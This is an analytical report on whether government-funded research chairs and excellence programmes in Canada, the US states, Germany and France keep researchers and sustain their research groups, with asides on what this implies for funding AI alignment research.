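Fourteen of the 18 chairholders from the first competition (78 per cent) planned to stay at their university after the award. Half of the team members surveyed wanted to remain in Canada, according to SSHRC/NSERC's summary. Of those still on a team, 41 per cent expected to be at the same university in five years and another 25 per cent elsewhere in the country.

These plans depended on money that had not yet arrived. Chairholders who were unsure about staying mostly wondered whether they could win comparable funding and whether the university would support the work. Staying is also a weak test of whether a research agenda lasts, because a professor can stay for twenty years while their group shrinks or turns to another subject. When the evaluators asked chairholders and university representatives about the end of the award, 49 per cent expected a large or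 extreme effect on the level of funding, a third expected one on the research itself, and 28 per cent expected one on their ability to keep students and staff.

Universities were supposed to have planned for this, but their proposals and sustainability plans often lacked concrete goals and commitments, and chairholders and universities sometimes expected different things. One university representative admitted that the institution had run the chair less effectively than it should have and had disappointed the chairholder. A university can easily promise to "support" a group seven years before it has to pay. The evaluators recommended firm commitments from the application stage onwards, with regular checks that universities were keeping them.

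Many chairholders and university vice-presidents also thought that seven years was too short. New chairholders had to build or refit a laboratory, buy equipment and recruit students before they could produce much, and then the money stopped abruptly. They could ask for more time, but not all knew this. The award could not be renewed, which the 2014 evaluators had already identified as a barrier to attracting and keeping researchers. Awards now last eight years but still cannot be renewed.

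It also typically took about three years from the announcement of a competition for many of its chairholders to start work. That delay may be tolerable in oceanography, but in AI, a proposal to test a particular kind of system could be out of date before the chairholder started.

SSHRC/NSERC's evaluators knew that intentions were only a preliminary measure. They expected the next evaluation to show whether the groups had lasted, since it would come more than five years after the first awards ended. CIHR's *At a Glance*, a planning document from the federal health research agency, listed that evaluation as under way in June 2025 and due for approval in the 2025–26 financial year. In May 2026, the Canada Excellence Research Chairs publications page still showed only the two earlier evaluations. Sixteen years after the first awards, the programme's published evaluations do not show how many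 of the first 18 groups still exist.

Chairholders may plan to stay in the country when their funding ends and still expect to lose most of their research group. The Canada 150 Research Chairs, a sister programme, began to run out in 2025. University Affairs' *The C150 Research Chairs program is ending* reported that most holders intended to stay in Canada. One of them, the Toronto chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, had brought in more than C$20 million and built a group of over 40 people who use AI to discover materials. His Canada CIFAR AI Chair was ending the same year, and he was also losing American funding. He expected the group to shrink to 10 people by 2026. A survey that asked only whether he planned to stay would have missed this loss.

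Some Canada Research Chairs told the Government of Canada's evaluators that they had left early because they did not know what support would follow their terms and another job offered a clearer future. A few asked for a transition period. Chairs can also end for reasons unrelated to the research. The agencies periodically recalculate how many chairs each university gets, and a university that loses one may choose to wind down an occupied chair over 18 months, even if it has a vacant one to give back.

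### Where the work looked likely to continue

Since nobody has counted the survivors, the best one can do is ask what the groups that expected to carry on had in common.

Of the 26 Excellence Chairs that SSHRC/NSERC studied, 20 were directly involved in projects funded by the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which gives large grants to whole universities, and four led such projects. In many cases this money would keep much of the group together. The chairs had arguably worked as intended, by making the groups strong enough to win the next competition, but the groups still relied on federal money. An alignment group that survived this way would be vulnerable if ministers lost interest in alignment. Some chairholders also felt that the size of their awards made other federal funders reluctant to add to them.

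A research agenda is probably also more likely to outlast the award when it involves professors whose salaries do not depend on it. The political scientist Jennifer Welsh, another Canada 150 chairholder, now directs the public policy school at McGill University that she came to help build, and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's institute at Simon Fraser University has 20 faculty members, according to University Affairs. These groups lose less when a chair ends than a laboratory staffed by postdoctoral researchers on short contracts. This is one reason to place a chair where a few colleagues already care about the subject, even though doing so makes the chair's own contribution harder to measure. That may be difficult in alignment research, because many departments have nobody else who works on it.

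Universities that had put in their own money had more at stake. Canada Excellence Research Chairs reported that the first 18 Excellence Chairs received C$40 million from their host universities between 2010 and 2013, with another C$24 million promised. In the later case studies, two of nine chairholders gave the university's support as a key reason for staying. Others said the infrastructure they had built was too significant to leave behind. A chemist with a custom-built laboratory has a reason to stay, but compute gives researchers less reason, because AI processors age quickly and a group that rents its compute has none left when it stops paying.

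An outside organisation that needs the results might do more to sustain a research agenda, and the Excellence Chairs mostly lacked one. Policy documents and government publications each made up less than 1 per cent of their output, and only three of the chairholders interviewed had been able to advise public bodies. One thought that opportunities to advise the government were rarer in Canada than abroad. A group that tests AI models might do better, since governments want to know what those models can do and could pay for repeated tests, but relying on such a customer could make the group less independent.

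Funders can also end their support gradually. In the period that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied, HHMI paid for about two more years when it decided not to renew a scientist, so that the laboratory could look for other money without dismissing its staff. The economists did not test whether this alone kept research going. For an alignment group whose engineers could get jobs at a frontier lab within weeks, two years' notice would at least let the professor offer them some job security.

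## Do chairs attract researchers and keep them at universities?

Universities can use a chair to recruit a researcher or to keep one they already employ. Canada's main scheme was at first used about equally for both, but is now used mostly to keep existing researchers. In Canada and in the American states with similar schemes, people who come for a chair often stay for many years. There is much less evidence on whether they stay because of the chair, or on where they go when they leave.

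Researchers who stay in the country may still leave their university or their field. A professor might move from Montreal to Vancouver, for example, or stay in Montreal but switch from alignment research to medical imaging.

### From recruiting to keeping

In the first ten years of the Canada Research Chairs, universities used about 46 per cent of the awards to recruit researchers, 31 per cent from abroad and 15 per cent from other Canadian universities. In the next ten years they used 14 per cent to recruit, according to the Government of Canada's 2023 programme evaluation. The other 86 per cent went to researchers the nominating university already employed.

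The true fall is probably smaller, because the programme classified people by where they worked when they were nominated. For example, a university might persuade a researcher in Boston to move by promising to nominate them for a chair. If the researcher starts in an ordinary post in September and the university nominates them the following spring, the programme records the award as retention, although the chair brought them to Canada. The evaluators found several such cases when they compared the programme's records with nomination files and interviews.

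Renewals may also exaggerate the fall in the share of recruits. Chairholders up for renewal already work at the university, and renewals have made up 36 per cent of nominations since 2015, whereas there were none in the programme's first years. If the records count renewals as retention, the share of recruits would have dropped even if universities had filled their new chairs as before.

The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment, defines attraction more generously, counting a researcher as attracted if they apply for equipment within 24 months of starting at the university. By that measure, its *Focusing on Results* (2018) found an even split between recruits and existing staff in its fund for individual researchers. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the people leading projects under that fund held Canada Research Chairs, so the finding also covers researchers without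 chairs.

| Count | Share recruited from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Programme records, 2010–11 to 2019–20 | 14% |
| Chairholders in the bibliometric study | Under 25% |
| Current chairholders, by their own account | 40% |
| Former chairholders, by their own account | 50% |
| Equipment fund applicants, April 2017 to February 2018 | 50% |

The direction of the shift from recruiting researchers to keeping them is more certain than its size. Current chairholders were less likely than former ones to have come from elsewhere, and universities' equipment applications also shifted from recruiting people to keeping them between 2006 and 2012.

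Some chairs neither attract nor keep researchers because they are vacant. When the Government of Canada's evaluators wrote their report, universities had filled 1,985 of 2,285 posts, leaving 13 per cent vacant, although the report gives the figure as about 9 per cent. The vacancy rate had averaged about 14 per cent over the previous decade. Some vacancies are ordinary gaps between one holder and the next. Universities also keep some chairs empty in case they lose one when the agencies next recalculate the allotments, because they would rather give up an empty chair than take one from a professor. One university representative said that this made it harder to recruit in time.

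### Would they have gone abroad?

In the evaluators' survey, 43 per cent of chairholders said they would probably have pursued their research in another country without the award. This figure includes both people who would have left Canada and people who would never have come. A quarter of respondents were working abroad when their university nominated them, and most of them would presumably have stayed there without a chair. If all of them answered yes, they account for 25 of the 43 percentage points, and the other 18 come from the three-quarters who were already in Canada. In that case, about one in four of those already in Canada would probably have left.

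Even that figure may be too high, since chairholders can easily say they would have emigrated and have an interest in the programme's survival. Still, a programme that stopped one in four of its resident holders from emigrating would have done something useful. But a university cannot easily tell which professors would leave, and it has reason to nominate its most valuable ones whether or not they would.

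Of the chairholders who came from another Canadian university, 81 per cent said the award was important in their decision to move. Chairs seem to be good at moving researchers between Canadian universities, but when one university uses federal money to hire from another, the country mostly pays to move a researcher it already had. Similarly, when a university uses a chair to keep a researcher from leaving for another Canadian university, the country mostly pays to keep someone who would have stayed in Canada anyway.

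### A fixed award buys less each year

Many of the people the evaluators interviewed blamed the drift towards retention partly on the value of the award. The yearly amounts have not changed since 2000. Consumer prices rose by 52.7 per cent between March 2000 and September 2022, so a Tier 1 award would have had to rise from C$200,000 to C$305,400 to keep up. C$200,000 in 2022 bought what about C$131,000 had bought in 2000, a loss of about 35 per cent in purchasing power. The Government of Canada's report gives the loss as 53 per cent, which is actually the rise in prices.

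On average, 21 per cent of an award in the programme goes to research. For a Tier 1 chair, that would be about C$42,000 a year, or about C$27,500 in 2000 prices. The salary share has been steady at around 73 per cent since 2009–10, although some interviewees thought universities had raised it in response to inflation. The research money has lost value since then because the whole award has lost value.

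A shrinking award probably also makes a university more inclined to nominate its own staff. Nominating a professor it already employs saves it part of a salary, however small the award. If it recruits from abroad, it must pay for a new salary, moving costs and perhaps a laboratory, and the award covers less of the total each year. If universities were also hiring fewer new professors, which would account for the similar shift in equipment applications, the shrinking award is only part of the explanation.

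Two earlier programme evaluations had recommended that the agencies raise the awards or link them to inflation. Instead, the government's 2018 budget mainly paid for 285 more chairs, along with the research stipend for new Tier 2 holders. Restoring the awards to their value in 2000 within the same budget would have meant supporting about 1,500 chairs instead of 2,285. Australia has chosen to fund fewer, larger awards. Its Laureate Fellowships offer about C$265,000 a year, plus a salary and the wages of four junior researchers, but only to 17 people a year.

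Recruits also consider more than the chair itself. Among chairholders who came from abroad, 66 per cent said the chance to apply for equipment funding was important, compared with 53 per cent of those nominated by their own university. One said they would not be in Canada without it, because their whole laboratory depended on a single instrument. Only about 36 per cent of chairs came with such funding between 2010–11 and 2018–19, at an average of C$168,700, and some chairholders had not known that their university could apply. Someone who needs compute to test AI models would have reason to ask about equipment funding before moving.

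### When the Canada 150 chairs ended

All the Canada 150 chairholders came from abroad, so the end of their scheme in 2025 should show whether such recruits stay. The Canada 150 Research Chairs' *Competition Results* reports 189 nominations, 26 approvals and 24 chairholders, and the programme's *News* reports that a 25th arrived in July 2018. In 2025, the scheme's final year, University Affairs reported that 20 were still active, or about four in five. The others may have left Canada, retired, moved to another post in the country or reached the end of their terms a little earlier.

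As with the first Excellence Chairs, the evidence on what happened after the money ended is mostly stated intentions and a few named cases. University Affairs profiled four holders who intended to stay. The University of Waterloo's *New horizons for Waterloo's Canada 150 Chairs* (2025) reported that both of its holders would continue as professors there. That makes six named people out of 20, and neither a university's news page nor a magazine for the university sector is likely to profile someone who is about to leave. Anyone could settle the question by finding out where the 25 holders work now and what remains of their groups, since a professor like Aspuru-Guzik counts as retained even if most of his group has gone.

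Nine of the first 24 chairholders were Canadians returning from abroad. Such returns seem to be common. The Canada Foundation for Innovation found that 51 per cent of the 533 researchers who came from other countries to work with its equipment between 2013 and 2017 were returning citizens or permanent residents. People with family in the country need less persuading to come and have more reasons to stay, so a funder should be careful about crediting the award when they come or stay. A government that wants alignment researchers may find its own citizens working in London or San Francisco the easiest to recruit.

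Events in other countries also helped Canada attract researchers. Some of the Canada 150 holders came partly because of the Brexit referendum or Donald Trump's first election. University Affairs reported in 2026 that most of the first 64 Goldenberg chairholders come from American institutions, and that several cited the political climate or the loss of research funding there. They start in July 2027, so their eight-year awards will run until 2035. By then the conditions that led them to leave the United States may have changed, and American universities could try to hire them back.

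### Endowed chairs in American states

Many American states pay for chairs through endowments. The state and a donor each contribute, and the university invests the money and spends only the earnings, so the fund need never run out. Hearn, McLendon and Lacy (2013), in *State-Funded “Eminent Scholars” Programs*, studied which states adopted such schemes to recruit accomplished scientists. They linked adoption to a combination of lagging behind other states and having research strengths to build on. Evidence on how well the schemes work comes mainly from state auditors.

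Georgia's auditors came closest to following chairholders over time. *Georgia Research Alliance* (2013), an audit named after the non-profit that runs the scheme, covers 72 Eminent Scholar chairs at six universities. For each chair, the Alliance and the university each put US$750,000 into an endowment, and the university either spends the earnings on the scholar's projects or reinvests them. Reinvestment protects the chair against inflation, which has reduced the real value of Canada's awards. Two of the 72 chairs came from endowments that had grown large enough to split.

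Between 1993 and 2012, departures caused 22 vacancies in 19 of the chairs. The audit's list of hiring dates shows that at the end of 2012, 13 of the 24 chairs that the state had funded by 1998 still had a holder hired in or before 1998. More than half had therefore kept the same person for about 14 years or longer. These figures show that many chairholders stayed, but they are weaker evidence that the chairs were the reason, because senior professors often stay anyway and the auditors had no comparison group.

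Counting departures also gives every chairholder equal weight. Six of the 64 scholars with data accounted for 43 per cent of the outside research money that the scholars themselves spent in 2012. The state would lose far more of this money by losing one of those six than by losing one of the 34 who each spent less than US$1 million.

An endowment preserves the post, but the university still has to fill it. The Georgia vacancies lasted from less than a year to seven years, and eight chairs were empty in December 2012, including one that no scholar had ever held. Postdoctoral researchers whose professor has left cannot wait several years for a replacement. Every replacement also needs a new laboratory or new equipment, for which the Alliance typically paid more than US$1 million per recruit. SaportaReport, an Atlanta news site, later reported that the average package had risen from about US$1.5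 million to US$2 million, and that the Alliance's state funding had fallen from US$40 million in 2009 to US$8 million in 2012.

The Alliance had a separate award for keeping researchers, which makes its records easier to interpret than Canada's. If a university believed that others were recruiting, or might recruit, one of its researchers, the Alliance would help it set up a US$250,000 endowment and add a grant of US$50,000 to US$100,000. Although the possibility of recruitment was enough to qualify, the Alliance had used the award for only six people by 2012.

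In 1998 Kentucky's legislature set aside US$110 million for endowed chairs, which universities had to match dollar for dollar. By June 2000 only 33 per cent of the money had gone to chairs and about half to research support, according to the Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts' *Examination of the Council on Postsecondary Education's Implementation* (2000). A working group had suggested a minimum endowment of US$2 million per chair, which would pay out US$100,000 a year at 5 per cent, but 30 of the 48 new chairs had less. The auditor argued that smaller endowments would not pay enough to attract leading scholars.

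The council in charge replied that universities needed to spend on laboratories and other support to attract people to the chairs. Georgia's recruitment packages suggest that it was at least partly right. But the state also matched donations for music, real estate and horticulture, which were outside the universities' chosen areas of focus. When a scheme depends on matching funds, donors influence which subjects benefit.

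Filling the chairs took years. The University of Kentucky had created 82 by 2005–06 and awarded 54, according to its *RCTF Endowment Match Program 2005-2006 Annual Report*. By 2017–18 it had filled 79 of 94, leaving 16 per cent empty, according to its *RCTF Endowment Match Program 2017-2018 Annual Report*. In Louisiana, the policy of the Board of Regents (2026) requires universities to use state-matched chairs to attract eminent scholars within a reasonable time of the match, and to keep doing so.

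### Keeping a university, a country or a field supplied

One molecular biologist left a chair at Georgia Health Sciences University for a post at Emory University, also in Georgia, and kept some funding ties to the Alliance. The chair was empty in 2012, but the researcher had stayed in the state. By contrast, nearly half of the Excellence Chairs' former team members had left Canada, and about half still worked in the chair's field.

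Recruiting from abroad does not by itself bring people into a particular field either. Five of the first 64 Goldenberg chairs have artificial intelligence in their titles, mostly for applying it to subjects such as semiconductors or the environment, and none is in alignment. Such schemes also do not often recruit from companies, where much of the experience with the strongest AI models is. Canadian universities recruited 976 researchers between 2013 and 2017 with the help of equipment from the Canada Foundation for Innovation. About one in ten came from outside academia, and companies supplied no more than 5 per cent in any year. The pattern may be different in artificial intelligence, where professors also leave universities for companies.

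A permanent chair can change subject when its holder leaves. When a Georgia scholar leaves, the university and the Alliance discuss the chair's area before looking for a successor. Canadian universities can also move a vacant Canada Research Chair to another subject, within limits. If an alignment professor left for a frontier lab, the university could quickly fill the chair with an excellent scientist from another field and report a success, but the country would have one fewer person able to check the lab.

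## Does funding centres and whole universities work better than funding individuals?

When a chairholder leaves, the university may stop working on the subject. A government can guard against this by funding a group of researchers or a whole university rather than one person. Germany and France have each spent billions of euros this way. The funding seems to have raised output by about 7 per cent at the universities that won it, but there is little sign that the best work improved. Many of the German groups have lasted for as long as the government kept paying, but as with chairs, there is hardly any evidence about what survives when the money stops.

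### What the government pays for

An excellence programme is a competition that concentrates public money on selected centres or universities. Reviewers judge one nominee for a chair, a research theme and its team for a centre, and a strategy for a university-wide award. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs fall between individual and centre funding, because they fund one person with a large team.

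The sums and the ends of the awards also differ:

| Award | Who receives it | Money | When the term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Research Chair, Tier 1 | A university, for one professor | C$200,000 a year | One renewal, then nothing |
| Humboldt Professorship | A university, for one professor | Up to €10 million over 7 years | The university provides a tenured post |
| German cluster of excellence | One or more universities, for a theme | €3 million to €10 million a year for 7 years | The group may compete again |
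| French IdEx award | A university, often newly merged | Income from an endowment, about €24 million a year on average | The state confirms or ends it after a trial period |

Even the smallest cluster receives about twice as much a year as the largest Humboldt Professorship. A cluster can therefore employ engineers and buy major equipment, which a Canada Research Chair cannot do.

### Germany's Excellence Initiative

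Germany's federal and state governments spent about €4.6 billion on the Excellence Initiative between 2006 and 2017, according to the Internationale Expertenkommission zur Evaluation der Exzellenzinitiative (2016), a commission of ten experts led by Dieter Imboden. The money funded graduate schools, clusters of excellence and "future concepts", which were strategies for whole universities.

The science ministers appointed the commission in the first half of 2014 but decided that December to continue the programme, more than a year before the commission reported in January 2016. The commission could therefore influence the design of the next programme, but hardly whether there would be one. kleineAnfragen's *Fortsetzung der Exzellenzinitiative* reproduces a question in which members of the German parliament complained about the order of events.

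The Imboden commission thought very well of the programme, which it believed had made German universities more dynamic and ended the illusion that they were all equally good. It admitted, however, that the data made it hard to prove that the programme had caused the changes the commission had observed.

Of the papers the clusters published between 2008 and 2011, 25.9 per cent were among the most cited tenth worldwide, compared with 22.6 per cent for the Max Planck Society, which runs Germany's best-known research institutes outside the universities. But the clusters may have brought together good researchers who would have written those papers anyway. The commission could not tell whether the funding had created new research or made existing research more visible, and the study behind the figures came with the same warning, as Times Higher Education's *Study shines light on success of Germany’s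 Excellence Initiative* reported.

Another finding suggests that much of the clusters' strong research came from regrouping existing work. The winning universities already produced an above-average share of highly cited papers before the programme began, and this lead grew marginally at most. If the clusters had added a lot of first-rate research, the universities' overall share should have risen, although a few clusters might be too small to noticeably change a large university's total.

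University rankings are not much help either. Times Higher Education's *Has ‘excellence’ funding brought a ‘German Harvard’ any closer?* reported that the Technical University of Munich rose from 53rd in the world in 2016 to 26th by 2025, and that its president attributed the rise to reforms the competitions had prompted. Gains at some other universities were less obvious. The commission had found no clear trend across three rankings up to 2015.

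### Mostly temporary posts

The programme paid for about 7,240 posts. The commission reported that 4,321 were for doctoral students and 1,362 for postdoctoral researchers, so roughly four in five were for people at an early and temporary stage of their careers. It counted only 434 posts, about 6 per cent, for professors and junior professors, and did not know how many of these were permanent.

This made an old German problem slightly worse. Many postdoctoral researchers compete for few permanent jobs, and the extra posts let more of them stay on without adding many permanent jobs. The commission concluded that the programme had tended to postpone the decision about who would have an academic career, which should come earlier. Exzellenzstrategie's *Excellent Institutions*, a page on the programme's website, lists the situation of scientific staff and academic career paths among the improvements.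 The commission did see some improvements, such as better-organised doctoral training and a few tenure-track posts, but the numbers above make its overall judgement more convincing than the website's.

Critics also claimed that universities had created four administrative posts for every scientist they hired. That cannot be true of the posts the programme paid for, because at least 84 per cent went to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. The other 1,123 posts presumably included junior group leaders and managers as well as technicians. For model evaluation, that figure is more worrying than the critics' claim, because it means the programme paid for few of the engineers who keep a testing system running.

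Winning professors also often taught less. This increased their colleagues' teaching load, and students saw less of the strongest researchers. Chairs may have the same side effect.

### Would the groups have survived?

Applicants were supposed to show how the work would continue after the award. The commission took this to mean that a university could pay for at least part of it from its own budget, from the state government or from ordinary grants. After talking to many universities, its members had the impression that most could do this only to a very limited extent or not at all. Some were counting on the next round of the competition, which the commission called risky and contrary to the original rules.

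The universities' explanation in 2015 is plausible, although they had a reason to sound helpless because they wanted the next round to be generous. German universities were short of money, so they treated the awards as extra income for urgent needs. Few had cut spending elsewhere to free money for the new priorities.

Clusters also tended to become separate units with their own budgets and managers, which university leaders found hard to control. This could help researchers who want to choose their own questions. But it also makes a cluster easier to drop, because a faculty that never paid for the group has little reason to take over its staff.

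The commission proposed giving universities 20 per cent on top of each cluster's award, partly to help them shift money towards the new subject. It also wanted to replace the future concepts with a premium of about €15 million a year for the ten best universities, awarded on past performance without an application. It thought competitions for strategies encouraged universities to invent showpiece projects that did not work well in practice. The governments kept a competition based on applications.

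### The selection rounds of 2025 and 2026

The successor programme, the Excellence Strategy, dates from 2016, and its first clusters started in January 2019. Each cluster can apply for €3 million to €10 million a year, three-quarters of it from the federal government, according to idw, a German science news service.

The second round was a much larger competition than that of any chair scheme. Researchers submitted 143 drafts for new clusters, and the organisers invited full proposals for 41 of them. These competed with the 57 existing clusters, and 418 reviewers from 31 countries assessed the 98 proposals, according to the Hessian Ministry of Science and Research, Arts and Culture. A commission of 39 academic experts and the federal and state science ministers made the final choice.

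In May 2025, Germany's Excellence Strategy selected 70 research clusters, of which 45 were renewals and 25 were new. They share €539 million a year for seven years from January 2026 (German Research Foundation, *Decisions in the Second Round of Competition under the Excellence Strategy*, 2025). That is about €7.7 million a year per cluster on average.

About four in five of the existing clusters won funding again, compared with about one in six of the new proposals. Some advantage is reasonable, because the existing clusters had already beaten others to win their first award, but it means that a field without a cluster starts a long way behind.

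Awards to whole universities have been even safer. All ten existing sites passed review and kept their funding in March 2026. On 2 October, the selection commission chose five more from eleven applicants: Freiburg, Jena, Cologne, and consortia in the Rhine-Main area and the Ruhr. There will be 15 sites from January 2027, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Entscheidungen über neue Exzellenzstandorte getroffen* (2026). The Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the federal and state governments on science, calls the funding permanent, although sites must pass reviews to keep it. Its chair promised a thorough study of the programme's effects, which would be useful because the Imboden report is almost eleven years old.

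### France's mergers and endowments

France started its Initiatives d'Excellence (IdEx) as part of a national investment plan. The plan put more than €20 billion into research and higher education, including €6.3 billion for IdEx (Carayol and Maublanc, 2024, *Can Money Buy Scientific Leadership?*). An international jury chose eight of 17 projects in 2011 and 2012. Most of the awards supported mergers, because French reforms had split many city universities into small, specialised ones.

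For each IdEx site, the state set aside an endowment averaging €800 million. A public agency invested it in safe assets, and the universities received a return of about 3 per cent a year. An endowment should outlast changes of government, and IdEx did survive three presidents. But the state kept the capital, and it later confirmed some awards and ended others. A fixed return also buys less each year as prices rise, which has eroded the value of the Canada Research Chairs too.

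France also funded groups of laboratories working on a shared theme, through a programme called LabEx (*laboratoires d'excellence*). LabEx is closer to the German clusters than IdEx is. Carayol and Maublanc studied only awards to whole universities, so their results don't show whether LabEx worked.

Official French judgements come partly from people who helped choose the winners. Le Prestre and colleagues (2018) drew on the experience of the international jury that assessed the universities, and thought the process promised to have a lasting impact on French higher education. The jury knew the projects well, but the paper is not an independent evaluation of the programme. John Ludden, a former research director at France's national research centre, was less satisfied with the system around the winners. He argued in *France’s university elite is anointed* that universities still answered to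 several ministries and research bodies, and that poor coordination of their supervision and funding often slowed the universities' decisions.

### About 7 per cent more papers

The best estimate of the university awards' effects comes from the economists Carayol and Maublanc, who studied the French and German programmes together. Nearly all the largest and strongest universities in each country had won, so comparing winners only with losers in the same country would not have worked. Carayol and Maublanc therefore also looked for similar universities in 13 other European countries.

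The study matched universities on their number of papers, the share of those papers among the most cited 10%, and their mix of subjects. The sample had 18 winners (11 French and 7 German) and 83 controls, and excluded German universities that had already won in the first phase. The study compared how each group's output changed after 2012, controlling for staff spending, regional research spending and anything that affected a whole country in a given year.

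There was no clear effect before 2015. After that, the winners did better than their controls by the following amounts per university:

| Kind of paper | Extra papers a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 189 | 6.7% |
| With foreign co-authors | 155 | 10.2% |
| With companies | 23 | 12.7% |
| Most cited 10% | 25 | 6.0%, not statistically significant |
| Most cited 1% | 4 | 7.6%, not statistically significant |

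The winners and controls were poorly matched. On a scale where 0 means that two groups have the same characteristics and 1 means that they do not overlap at all, the difference between winners and controls was still 0.92, partly because few universities are as large as the winners. The German universities may have been improving slightly faster than their controls beforehand, which would exaggerate the programme's effect. Two French public bodies, including the national research agency, also helped to fund the study. However, the winners and controls as a whole had followed similar paths before 2012, and the main result held when the economists left out British universities.

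The amount of research may have grown less than the number of papers. About 82 per cent of the extra papers had foreign co-authors, whereas the figures imply that about 54 per cent of the winners' papers did in 2012. If each university gets full credit for a shared paper, joining more collaborations raises its count quickly. International collaboration was one of the programme's aims, so the increase is a success on those terms, but it is weaker evidence that the universities could do more by themselves.

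Without the adjustments for national trends, the winners only kept their position relative to similar universities abroad, and the French and German universities that won nothing fell behind their foreign counterparts. The excellence money had let the winners' staff spending keep up with that of their foreign counterparts. Carayol and Maublanc suggest, without settling the question, that the two governments may have neglected broader reforms while running the competitions.

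### Is a centre better value than a chair?

Carayol and Maublanc estimate that €1 million bought 22.5 extra papers, at about €44,000 each. Carayol called this "a very rough estimate" in Science|Business' *Universities that did not win excellence funding may have been neglected*. On the fairest reading of the Canadian figures, a C$100,000-a-year Tier 2 chair adds about one paper a year, so the centres look cheaper per paper.

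The comparison is weak because the two figures count different things. When a chair covers a professor's salary, the university can spend the money it saves on other work. Papers resulting from that spending are included in a study of whole universities but not in the chairholder's record.

Individual funding appears to do better on quality. Support from HHMI, an American charity that funded scientists for years at a time, raised their number of papers in the most cited 1 per cent about two and a half times as much as it raised their total. In the French and German universities, the two increases were about the same. Carayol and Maublanc conclude that money for whole universities has a more diluted effect, which makes sense because a university spreads it over many people.

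But the Canada Research Chairs also fund individuals, and the Government of Canada's study found no gain in citations. HHMI chose researchers from a small elite, paid them generously and tolerated failure, so its results may depend more on those choices than on funding individuals. There seems to be no study that compares similar researchers given either a chair or a place in a centre.

### The argument over concentration

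The strongest practical reason to concentrate money is that some work needs a group. A cluster can share equipment that no single professor could justify, and some German clusters bought and used large instruments jointly with research institutes outside the universities. Joint papers between universities and these institutes also became more common after the programme began, and the Imboden commission cited an analysis that attributed a significant share of the increase to the programme. For alignment research, the equivalent would be a shared pool of compute and a few engineers who maintain the tests for several professors.

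Clusters also recruited well, hiring 48 per cent of their professors from abroad. If one professor leaves, the others can look after the students and equipment and continue work in the subject while the university looks for a successor. In Georgia, some endowed chairs stood empty for years. No one has measured how often a cluster survives the loss of its leader, so the argument that clusters cope better with departures rests on common sense, though it is a fairly good one.

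However, concentrated funding tends to go to institutions that are already well funded. The winners were already the strongest universities, existing clusters had a far higher success rate than new ones, and the commission's proposed premium would have rewarded only past performance. Times Higher Education's *German excellence strategy ‘harmed research quality’* (2020) reported an analysis suggesting that the German scheme may also have pushed academics to split their results across more papers. Carayol and Maublanc found no harm to the number of highly cited papers, but no clear benefit either.

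The rise in papers with companies is awkward for a government that wants outside checks on industry. Both programmes aimed to increase collaboration with companies, and they did best on that measure. If a centre for testing frontier models reported a 13 per cent rise in joint papers with frontier labs, it would have met the same target while becoming less independent.

### How long does each last?

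The 45 German clusters that won renewal in 2025 have funding until the end of 2032, for a total of 14 years, while a Canada Excellence Research Chair lasts eight. This longer funding is the clearest advantage of the German model, and it comes from letting groups compete for renewal. A Tier 1 Canada Research Chair can also last 14 years with its one renewal, but it pays for far less.

A Humboldt Professorship is probably the most secure of these awards for the professor, because it comes with a guaranteed post. Most of a cluster's staff are on temporary contracts and have no such guarantee. The group may still exist in ten years with almost entirely different people, which is fine if the senior researchers stay and pass on what they know.

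Someone could count how many professorships, laboratories and research themes from the 12 clusters that lost their funding at the end of 2025 still exist in 2030, and do the same for the Canadian chairs that have ended. Governments would then have a much better basis for choosing between funding groups and funding individuals.

A new field might not be able to wait to find out which approach works better, or for the next competition. If Germany keeps to seven-year rounds, an alignment group that missed the last one could not start as a cluster until 2033. It would also need enough established researchers to be credible against groups with decades of results, whereas a chair needs only one.

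## What happened when governments paid for chairs in artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence is the closest precedent for alignment research, because governments paid for chairs in a young subject while companies were trying to hire the same people. Canada started in 2017, and Germany and France followed. Canada's programme now has more than 140 chairholders and recruits newcomers much more often than the country's older chairs do. It is hard to say whether the programme has made Canada stronger in AI, because the evaluators mostly asked people who had received the money. The programme nearly ran out of funds in 2026, and the computers promised to its researchers came one to two years late.

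### How Canada's AI chairs grew

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the AI strategy, has studied the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs twice. The first programme evaluation, ISED (2022), follows the chairs to March 2021. The second, ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), has January 2025 on its cover but includes data up to that March. Together with later announcements, they give the number of active chairs:

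| Date | Active AI chairs |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 43 |
| 2019–20 | 80 |
| 2020–21 | 105 |
| 2021–22 | 113 |
| 2022–23 | 121 |
| 2023–24 | 129 |
| July 2025 | 126 |
| May 2026 | 143 |

Of the 105 chairholders in March 2021, the programme had recruited 55 and retained 50. The share of recruits is much lower in the Canada Research Chairs, where it has fallen to 14 per cent. But the recruits did not necessarily come from abroad. CIFAR (2021) reported that 62 of the first 114 chairholders were taking up their first faculty position in Canada, and these could include people who had just finished a doctorate in Toronto.

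The share may also fall as renewals build up, as it did in the Canada Research Chairs program. The AI chairs are now reaching that stage. CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) announced two new chairholders and ten returning ones, and the list Davidson published in May 2026 has 22 new names and 20 renewals.

The AI chairs also spend their money differently from the Canada Research Chairs, which mostly pay ordinary salaries and spend far less on students. At one of the three national institutes, 42 per cent of the chair money spent between January 2019 and March 2021 went to graduate students' salaries and training, and 40 per cent to salary supplements for the chairholders, according to ISED. Supplements add to a professor's salary, so they help universities compete with companies' offers.

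The supplement is small, however. If universities still split the money as that institute did, an award of C$114,000 a year would add about C$46,000 to the professor's pay and leave about C$48,000 for students, enough for one or two doctoral students. The awards also seem to have shrunk. The first phase of the strategy earmarked C$86.5 million for the chairs, or about C$760,000 for each of the 114 chairholders named by the end of 2021, while the average in May 2026 was C$570,000. The two figures may not cover quite the same costs, but inflation would make the real drop larger.

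### What the chairholders said

The strongest figures in the programme's favour come from a survey for its second evaluation. Of the 120 chairholders surveyed, 72 replied. Among those who replied, 61 per cent said they had considered a similar post abroad, 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without the money, and 65 per cent said CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research.

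Chairholders had answered the question about other posts in the first survey too:

| What else they considered | First survey (52 replies) | Second survey (72 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts abroad | 42% | 40% |
| Posts in Canada and abroad | 33% | 21% |
| Posts elsewhere in Canada | 10% | 10% |
| Nothing else | 15% | 19% |

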